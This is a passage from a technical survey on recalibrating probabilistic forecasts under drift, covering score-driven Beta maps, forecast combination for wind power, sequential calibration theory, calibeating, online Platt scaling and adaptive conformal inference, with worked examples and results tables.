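For forecasts of quantities, *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (Wu and Griffin, 2026) also adjusts the map after each outcome, but without a prior or a posterior. Like the earlier corrections for quantities, the method replaces a forecast distribution F with τ(F), where τ is a smooth rising map. This changes the log score by log τ′(u), where u is the probability integral transform (PIT) of the outcome. The method then moves the map's parameters a small step along the gradient of log τ′(u), the direction that would have most improved the latest forecast's log score. Econometricians call such models score-driven, because "score" is also a name for this gradient.

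The simpler of their two maps is the distribution function of a Beta distribution with parameters a and b. Then

log τ′(u) = (a − 1) log u + (b − 1) log(1 − u) − log B(a, b),

where B is the beta function, and the gradients are

log u − ψ(a) + ψ(a + b) for a, and

log(1 − u) − ψ(b) + ψ(a + b) for b,

where ψ is the derivative of log Γ. If a = b = 1, the map makes no correction, and the gradients simplify to 1 + log u and 1 + log(1 − u).

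Suppose the outcome lands high in the forecast distribution, with a PIT value of 0.98. Starting from a = b = 1, the gradients are

1 + log 0.98 = 0.98 for a, and

1 + log 0.02 = −2.91 for b.

With a step size of 0.02, a becomes 1.02 and b becomes 0.94. For the next forecast, the corrected distribution gives the top tenth of the original distribution a probability of 11.6% and the bottom tenth 9.0%, instead of 10% each. If the next PIT value is 0.02, the two parameters swap steps and both end up below 1. The map then puts more probability in both tails, which is the right correction for forecasts that are too narrow. PIT values near 0.5 raise both parameters and make the forecasts narrower.

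The full method transforms the parameters to keep a and b positive, and scales each step by the typical size of recent gradients. It also splits each parameter into a slow part, which keeps every step, and a fast part, which fades back to zero, so that a temporary error doesn't have a permanent effect. Since it isn't known how fast the parameters should change, Wu and Griffin run five versions, from one that never moves to one that moves rapidly. They average the versions with weights based on past log scores, and discount old scores with a forgetting factor of 0.95.

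The second map is a spline. With five intervals it has 16 parameters and can correct PIT histograms with several humps, which a Beta map cannot.

Isotonic regression does not fit this scheme. It has no fixed set of parameters to update, because its blocks appear and merge as data arrive. It is also a step function, with zero slope within blocks and infinite slope between them, so log τ′(u) has no usable gradient. Joining the steps with straight lines makes the slopes finite but erratic, as in the software studies. A user can still make isotonic regression follow drift by refitting it with weights that shrink as the data age, because the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm works equally well with weighted averages.

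### Wind power

The Beta map was already in use for combining forecasts. An average of several calibrated distributions is usually too wide. For example, if two forecasts each have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, but one is centred on 18 degrees and the other on 22, the average of their distributions has a standard deviation of 2.8. Applying a Beta map to the average can narrow it.

In *CRPS-based online learning for nonlinear probabilistic forecast combination*, Van der Meer, Pinson and colleagues (2024) update both the weights of the forecasters and the Beta map after each outcome, using the gradient of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). On simulated stationary data, the method performed nearly as well as the best fixed combination in hindsight. On data from a French wind farm, it performed better. The fixed combination was chosen using all the outcomes, so the updated one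 could do better only because the best weights and map changed over time.

Kariniotakis, van der Meer and Camal (2023), in *Improving probabilistic wind power forecasting*, describe a test that combined nine forecasts for a 16-megawatt wind farm in France, made by three statistical methods from three weather models. The combination had a CRPS 1.5% better than the best single forecast 15 minutes ahead and 7.5% better 24 hours ahead. These gains include the benefit of combining forecasts, so they don't show how much the changing Beta map contributed.

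### Reading the error from the forecast's shape

Gradient steps react to an error only after it has appeared in the PIT values. Wu and Griffin's second method also uses the current forecast. When the combined forecasters disagree, their average forecast becomes wider, which is visible before the outcome is known. The method measures eight features of the combined distribution, such as its spread, skewness and tail lengths, and ranks each against its own history. A small neural network, which they refit periodically on past data, turns these ranks into the parameters of a first map. The gradient-driven map then corrects the remaining error.

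They tested both methods on simulated series of 2,001 periods, combining 20 forecasters. The benchmark was a single map refitted every 50 periods on all past PIT values. The table shows the average gain in log score (natural logarithms) over the uncorrected combination, using Beta maps.

| Error in the combined forecasts | One map for all past data | Gradient steps | Gradient steps and forecast shape |
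|---|---|---|---|
| Always too narrow | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| Always biased in the same direction | 0.104 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| Too wide, by a varying amount | 0.069 | 0.053 | 0.129 |
| Switching between opposite errors | 0.025 | 0.116 | 0.143 |

In the last case, the two errors nearly cancelled over the whole series, so a single map made almost no correction. On average, the forecasters disagreed for about 100 periods at a time and agreed for about 200, and these stretches were long enough for gradient steps to help. The method that used the shape of the forecast responded much faster. When the forecasters began to disagree, it gained about 0.2 in the first period, while the other two methods' gains stayed near zero for at least 30 periods.

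When the correct map had two or three humps, Beta maps gained almost nothing, whether or not they changed over time. A spline refitted on all past data gained 0.048 and 0.080.

### The cost of adapting when nothing changes

In the first two rows of the table, the error never changed, and the map fitted to all past data was best. Gradient steps scored worse by 0.015 to 0.021 per period, and spline maps by a similar amount. With a constant step size, the parameters keep reacting to chance. In large-sample theory, estimating two parameters from n cases worsens the log score by about 1/n, so a loss of 0.02 is what one would expect from a map fitted to the latest 50 outcomes. Gradient steps also scored worse in the third row, where the error did change, because most of the error was permanent.

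Moving maps can also make the corrected PIT values correlated over time, because each correction depends on recent PIT values. In one scenario, Wu and Griffin tested for this correlation in combinations under 12 different settings. About 7 passed before correction and none passed after correction with a moving Beta map, although the PIT histograms had become flat.

Tanner and colleagues found the same drawback in simulated survival data with a constant death rate of 5% a year, where every method of updating left the forecasts further from perfect calibration than no updating. The original model came from 10,000 people followed for a year, with about 500 deaths. Three months of follow-up on as many people gives about 125 deaths, so chance moves the estimated rate by about 9%. By this arithmetic, replacing the old rate with the new estimate improves the forecasts only if the true rate has moved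 by about 8% or more, for example from 5% to 5.4% a year. In simulations where the rate fell to 2% or rose to 8%, quarterly updating was clearly better.

### Exchange rates and inflation

Maps that change over time brought only modest gains on real economic data. Wu and Griffin combined 32 models to forecast the monthly returns of nine currencies against the dollar, using data from 1990 to 2020. The combined forecasts were close to calibrated, and no correction improved the log score significantly. The spline refitted on all past data lowered the score by about 0.04 a month for the Norwegian krone and the Canadian dollar. The two moving Beta maps were the only corrections that never made the forecasts significantly worse.

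A second way of combining the models gave forecasts that were too wide, with 90% intervals that contained the outcome up to 96% of the time. For these forecasts, the moving Beta maps improved the log score for the euro, the Swiss franc and the yen by up to 0.05 a month. They did better than a single map for most currencies, perhaps because the forecasts were most excessively wide in the early years.

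Wu and Griffin combined four models to make quarterly forecasts of US inflation up to 2014. The combination tended to overestimate inflation, and every correction flattened the PIT histogram. The Beta map fitted to all past data improved the log score by 0.032 and the gradient-driven Beta map improved it by 0.026, though neither gain was statistically significant. The spline fitted to all past data worsened the score by 0.045, which is unsurprising because it had 13 parameters and at most 150 PIT values to fit. The four moving maps improved the 95% intervals by between 2% and 9% on a score that penalises both width and misses, and the gain was significant at the 5% level for three of them.

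The ranking changed on a shorter test period of 100 quarters, where the Beta map fitted to all past data lowered the log score by 0.068 and the gradient-driven one raised it by 0.015. Before any correction, the second way of combining the models, which itself adjusts for their changing biases, had a log score about 0.09 per quarter better than the first. Only one of the six corrections improved its log score further, by 0.015, and all six worsened its CRPS.

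## Can calibration be guaranteed without assuming anything about the data?

Methods that model drift still assume something about it, such as how fast the recalibration map can change. Since the 1990s, game theorists have studied how to stay calibrated without any assumptions about the data. A forecaster can do this by choosing some forecasts at random, but the guarantee applies only to the record as a whole. The forecasts can still be miscalibrated in every part of it.

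### A game against an arbitrary sequence

The theory treats forecasting as a game of T rounds. In each round, the forecaster states a probability and an opponent decides whether the event happens. The opponent knows the forecaster's method and the whole history. The forecaster wants a small total calibration error,

Σ_p |(number of events after forecasts of p) − p × (number of forecasts of p)|.

Dividing this by T gives the expected calibration error (ECE), with a separate bin for each stated value. The opponent could have chosen any real sequence of rainy days or loan defaults, so a guarantee that holds in this game holds under every kind of drift.

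Oakes's 1985 proof showed that no forecaster who follows a fixed rule can guarantee calibration against an opponent who chooses the outcomes. The opponent only has to make the event happen when the forecast is 50% or less and prevent it otherwise. Gupta and Ramdas also credit this argument to Dawid.

In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can guarantee calibration by randomising, as long as the opponent has to choose the outcome before the forecaster draws the forecast. In a simpler method that Foster published a year later, the forecaster states only values on a grid, such as 0%, 10%, …, 100%, and records the error at each value. At 0% there can be too many events but never too few, and at 100% there can be too few but never too many. So if no value on the grid has zero error, there must be two neighbouring values with too many events at the lower one and too few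 at the upper one, and the forecaster picks between them at random. If some value does have zero error, the forecaster states it.

Suppose 10 more events than forecast have happened when the forecaster said 40%, and 5 fewer when the forecaster said 50%. The squares of these two errors add up to 125. If the forecaster said 40% again, an event would raise this sum by 12.4. Instead the forecaster says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. The expected sum then rises by 0.95 if the event happens and by 0.89 if it doesn't, so the opponent gains almost nothing from either choice.

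### How small the error can be

If the sum of the squared errors grows by about 1 per round, the total error after T rounds on a grid of m values is roughly √(mT). Rounding to the grid adds at most about T/m. As *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) explains, the two terms balance when m is about T^(1/3), giving a total error of about T^(2/3).

For more than two decades nobody improved on this rate. In 2025, Dagan and others lowered the exponent by an unspecified amount and proved that no method can do better than T^0.54389. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3. The table applies these rates to a million forecasts, as if every constant of proportionality were 1.

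| Source of the rate | Total error grows as | Average error after a million forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, if the outcomes are fair coin tosses | T^0.5 | 0.10 points |
| Best proven lower limit | T^0.54389 | 0.18 points |
| Best proven method | T^0.66294 | 0.95 points |
| Classical method | T^0.66667 | 1.00 point |

The improvement matters only in theory. If both methods had the same constants, the new one would need about 10^81 forecasts to reach half the classical method's error. Dai and Fishelson's proof also doesn't yield an efficient algorithm, although *Efficient Sequential Calibration* gives one with an unspecified exponent below 2/3.

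Part of the difficulty comes from the error measure. If half of all events happen and a forecaster always says 50%, the ECE is zero. If the forecaster then adds a different tiny amount to each forecast, every forecast gets its own bin and the ECE rises to about 50 points. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, proved that under a measure that treats nearby forecasts as nearly the same, the best possible total error over T forecasts grows as √T.

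Under this kind of measure, the forecaster does not need to randomise. Against the opponent described above, a fixed rule could alternate between 49.9% and 50.1%. Events would follow every forecast of 49.9% and none of 50.1%, so the ECE would be very high, but moving each forecast by 0.1 points to 50% would make the record perfectly calibrated. Ji and Gu cite an explicit fixed rule from 2025 whose first T forecasts are always within a total distance of 2√T + 1 of a calibrated record, or an average of about 0.2 points per forecast after a million. This guarantee is more useful for most users, who would act the same way on 49.9% and 50.1%.

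### Why calibration alone is cheap

All these methods use only past forecasts and outcomes, so they can't take weather conditions into account. Gupta and Ramdas ran Foster's method on historical rain data, and in the long run it forecast the average frequency of rain.

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) consider a place where it rains every other day. They split the Brier score into calibration error, which is the reliability term of the earlier decomposition, and refinement, which is uncertainty minus resolution. Lower refinement is better.

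| Forecast on rainy and dry days | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The second forecaster is calibrated, but its forecasts don't distinguish one day from another. The third sorts the days perfectly but is badly calibrated. A useful method should therefore start from an existing forecaster and fix its calibration without losing the sorting.

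### Recalibrating an existing forecaster

Kuleshov and Ermon (2017), in *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary*, named this task online recalibration and solved it with a simple construction:

1. Divide the scale from 0% to 100% into equal bands, and give each band its own copy of a calibrated method such as Foster's.
2. When the original forecaster states a probability, find its band and issue the forecast of that band's copy.
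3. When the outcome arrives, update only that copy.

The combined forecasts are calibrated because each copy's forecasts are. They are also nearly as accurate as the originals, because the original forecasts are almost constant within a narrow band, and calibrated forecasts score at least as well as any constant on a proper score. Kuleshov and Ermon prove that no method can guarantee both calibration and nearly the original accuracy for a score that isn't proper. For example, if every third event happens, a calibrated forecaster ends up forecasting 1/3, with an average absolute error of 0.44, while someone who always forecasts 0 has an average error of 0.33.

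The price of assuming nothing is slow learning. Gupta and Ramdas give a version of the guarantee for bands of width ε, in which the expected calibration error is at most

ε/2 + 2/(ε√T).

With ten bands, the bound on the error is 25 points after 10,000 forecasts and 7 points after a million. The real error is probably much smaller, because real data are not chosen to defeat the forecaster, but the guarantee is weak for a record of ordinary length. Okoroafor, Sun and Kleinberg later found a method that reaches calibration at a faster rate, in *Faster Recalibration of an Online Predictor via Approachability*.

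### Forecasts of quantities

Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov (2023), in *Calibrated Regression Against an Adversary Without Regret*, extended the construction to forecast distributions. To correct the probability that a quantity is at most z, they find the band containing the stated probability F(z) and replace F(z) with the forecast from that band's copy. The copy for the band starting at 30% estimates how often the probability integral transform (PIT) is at most 0.3. This is an online version of the G(F(y)) correction, with guarantees for the calibration error and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). On four standard data sets it lowered the calibration error by 65% to 79%, though the paper doesn't describe these data as drifting.

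Marx and Kuleshov (2024), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences*, cover many kinds of calibration with one argument. They express the error of a forecast as a list of numbers, such as whether the outcome fell below each quantile minus how often it should have. Let π_t be this list in round t and S_t the running total. The squared length of the total changes by

|S_t|² − |S_{t−1}|² = 2 S_{t−1}·π_t + |π_t|².

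They prove that there is always a forecast for which the first term on the right is zero or negative whatever the outcome. If |π_t|² never exceeds B, then |S_T|² is at most BT, and the average error |S_T|/T is at most √(B/T). They don't need to randomise the forecasts because they smooth the error measure so that it changes gradually with the forecast.

Finding that forecast exactly can be very hard, so their practical program, ORCA, searches for it approximately and loses the formal guarantee. They compared ORCA with an isotonic map refitted at every step on all past data, using 1,000 hours of Texas wind power and 1,000 months of sunspot counts. The table converts their calibration scores into the typical gap, in percentage points, between a quantile's stated probability and how often outcomes fell below it.

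| Original forecaster | Data | No correction | Isotonic | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient trees | Wind | 4.1 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| Neural network | Wind | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Adaptive tree | Wind | 4.6 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| Past outcomes only | Wind | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Gradient trees | Sunspots | 3.2 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Neural network | Sunspots | 2.2 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Adaptive tree | Sunspots | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
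| Past outcomes only | Sunspots | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

ORCA improved calibration in all eight cases, while isotonic regression worsened it in five. But the measure favours ORCA. If too many outcomes have fallen below the 10% quantile so far, ORCA lowers that quantile until the totals balance, even if the lower quantile is wrong for the coming hours. The error of the forecast mean rose in six cases, by up to 12%.

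### Calibeating

Foster and Hart's even simpler method replaces a forecast of 70%, for example, with the frequency of the event on all earlier occasions when the forecaster said 70%. They call this "calibeating" because the corrected forecasts beat the original Brier score by the calibration error, apart from a small remainder.

The proof needs one identity. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the outcomes that followed forecasts of 70%, and let x̄ᵢ be the average of the first i. Then

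Σ (xᵢ − x̄ₙ)² = Σ (1 − 1/i)(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ₋₁)².

The left side is the penalty of someone who knew the final average from the start. Each term on the right is the penalty of someone who used only the average so far, reduced by a fraction 1/i. The extra cost of not knowing the future is therefore at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is about ln n. If 1,000 forecasts of 70% come true 40% of the time, the correction gains 0.09 on the Brier score and costs at most 0.008. With N different stated values, the average extra cost is at most

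(N/T)(ln(T/N) + 1).

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibeating Made Simple*, proved that no method can make this total extra loss grow more slowly than N ln(T/N). They also found a randomised method that achieves this rate while keeping its own forecasts calibrated. Foster and Hart's simple rule does not guarantee calibrated forecasts, because it forecasts running averages, which can be different every time.

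### Online Platt scaling

Gupta and Ramdas apply calibeating to a better starting forecast, Platt scaling whose two parameters, a and b, are adjusted slightly after every outcome. Over any sequence, the total log score of these forecasts exceeds that of the best fixed a and b in hindsight by at most an amount proportional to log T. The constant in the proven bound is large. If (a, b) may lie up to 2 from the origin, the bound is about 505 after 10,000 forecasts, or 0.05 per forecast. The usual large-sample excess from estimating two parameters is only about 9 in total.

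In one simulation, the chance of an event alternated between 10% and 90% as a variable x increased, and x drifted upwards over 6,000 cases. The original model was trained on the first 1,000 cases and forecast them well, but by the end its forecasts were high when the event was unlikely and low when it was likely. Online Platt scaling then learned a negative slope and reversed the forecasts, which no non-decreasing map could do.

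They also created drift in four real data sets by sorting the cases. For example, they sorted 12,000 bank customers roughly by age and trained the model on the first 1,000. Online Platt scaling had a lower calibration error than a fixed map and a slightly lower one than refitting every few hundred cases on all past data. Calibeating the online Platt forecasts in ten bands gave the lowest calibration error on every data set. Sharpness, which is resolution measured on another scale, fell by about 0.005. This simple averaging has no guarantee for its own calibration error. The randomised version has one that holds for any sequence, but it usually did worse.

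### Adaptive conformal inference

Many users need only an interval that contains the outcome, say, 90% of the time. Conformal prediction builds one from the sizes of past errors. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès made it adaptive in 2021. Their method replaces the target miss rate α = 10% with a working rate α_t, uses the corresponding quantile of past errors, and then updates

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t),

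where miss_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.9 points, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.1 points.

Adding up these updates shows that the average miss rate differs from α by exactly (α_{T+1} − α₁)/(γT). The working rate can't go far outside 0 to 1, because at 0 or below the interval is infinite and can't miss, and at 1 or above it is empty and always misses. So if the method starts at 10%, the average miss rate after 10,000 forecasts is within 0.9 points of 10% for any data.

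This guarantee can also be met without any forecasting skill. A forecaster who gives an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time has a miss rate of exactly 10%.

### What the guarantee is worth under drift

Suppose the forecaster says 50% every time through two periods of 1,000 forecasts each. Events happen 30% of the time in the first period and 70% in the second. Half the events happened over the whole record, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, even though every forecast was 20 points away from the event rate in its period.

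Kuleshov and Ermon's method can leave this forecaster's 50% unchanged and still meet its guarantee. Foster and Hart's rule replaces every forecast with the average of all past outcomes. The table shows how much higher each approach's Brier score is than that of someone who knew the right frequency in each period.

| Forecast | First period | Second period | Whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
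| Average of all past outcomes | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.041 |
| Average restarted when the frequency changes | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The average of all past outcomes is nearly right throughout the first period, but it is 40 points too low at the start of the second and still 20 points too low at the end. As the theorem guarantees, its total score almost equals that of the best single correction for the whole record, but in this example that correction leaves the forecasts at 50%.

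The loss affects people who use the forecasts. Suppose someone loses 0.6 for a false alarm and 0.4 for a missed event, and so acts only when the probability exceeds 60%. In the second period, that person never acts and loses 0.28 per forecast, whereas always acting would have reduced the loss to 0.18.

### Guarantees for every period

A user who knows when conditions may change can restart the method or keep separate records for each period. Foster and Hart's proof allows this because bins can have any labels, so "70% in winter" and "70% in summer" can be different bins. The method's added loss grows with the number of bins. With 10,000 forecasts and ten stated values, their bound on this loss is 0.008, and splitting the record into ten periods raises it to 0.056. In ordinary data the added loss is at most about a quarter of the bound, or 0.014 with ten periods. That is still several times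 the average improvement of 0.0036 from the best correction in the tabular experiments of Berta and colleagues.

Marx and Kuleshov's argument works for overlapping groupings, such as seasons and weekdays. A user can have n guarantees at once, but each limit on the average error is √n times as large.

If the dates of change are unknown, the forecaster can aim for low adaptive regret, which means scoring nearly as well in every stretch of time as the best fixed correction for that stretch. Elad Hazan and Comandur Seshadhri developed a general method for this in 2009. Applied to running averages, it works as follows:

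1. On each day t, start a new running average that uses only outcomes from that day on, and give it a share 1/t of the total weight.
2. Issue the weighted average of all the running averages' forecasts.
3. After the outcome, multiply each weight by the probability that its running average gave to the outcome.

Consider a stretch from day s to day e. The average that starts on day s gets a share of 1/s, and averages that start later reduce it by the factors s/(s + 1), …, (e − 1)/e. Multiplying 1/s by these factors gives 1/e, so over the stretch the combined forecast's total log score is at most ln e worse than this average's, where e is the day number.

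In the two-period example, ln 2,000 is 7.6, and learning the new frequency from 1,000 outcomes adds about 4, so the total penalty in the second period is at most about 12, compared with 82 for always saying 50%. In the first period, the limit is 11, while a plain running average would have had a penalty of about 4. The guarantee is of little use for short periods. Over the last 50 forecasts, the limit is about 10, or 0.2 per forecast, which is more than twice the penalty of always saying 50%. Gupta and Ramdas suggest that methods of this kind might improve online Platt scaling on drifting data, but did not test them.

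Adaptive conformal inference already limits how far the miss rate can stray from its target over any stretch of forecasts, because the updates add up the same way from any starting point. With a step size of γ = 0.01, the miss rate over any 1,000 forecasts is within about 10 points of the target, and with γ = 0.05 it is within about 2. But the larger step makes the intervals erratic. Three misses in a row lower the rate used to set the next interval from 10% to below zero, which makes that interval infinite.

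Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments*, give a method that guarantees a smaller error when the data change little. If the data pass through W regimes, each with a constant event frequency, the method's total calibration error over T forecasts grows as √(WT), up to logarithmic factors, without knowing W in advance. With a million forecasts, and constants and logarithmic factors set to 1, that is 1,000 for one regime and 2,000 for four, compared with 10,000 for the classical method. It reaches 10,000 at 100 regimes. But they measure the error over the whole sequence, so a forecaster who said 50% throughout both periods of the example would have a total error of zero.
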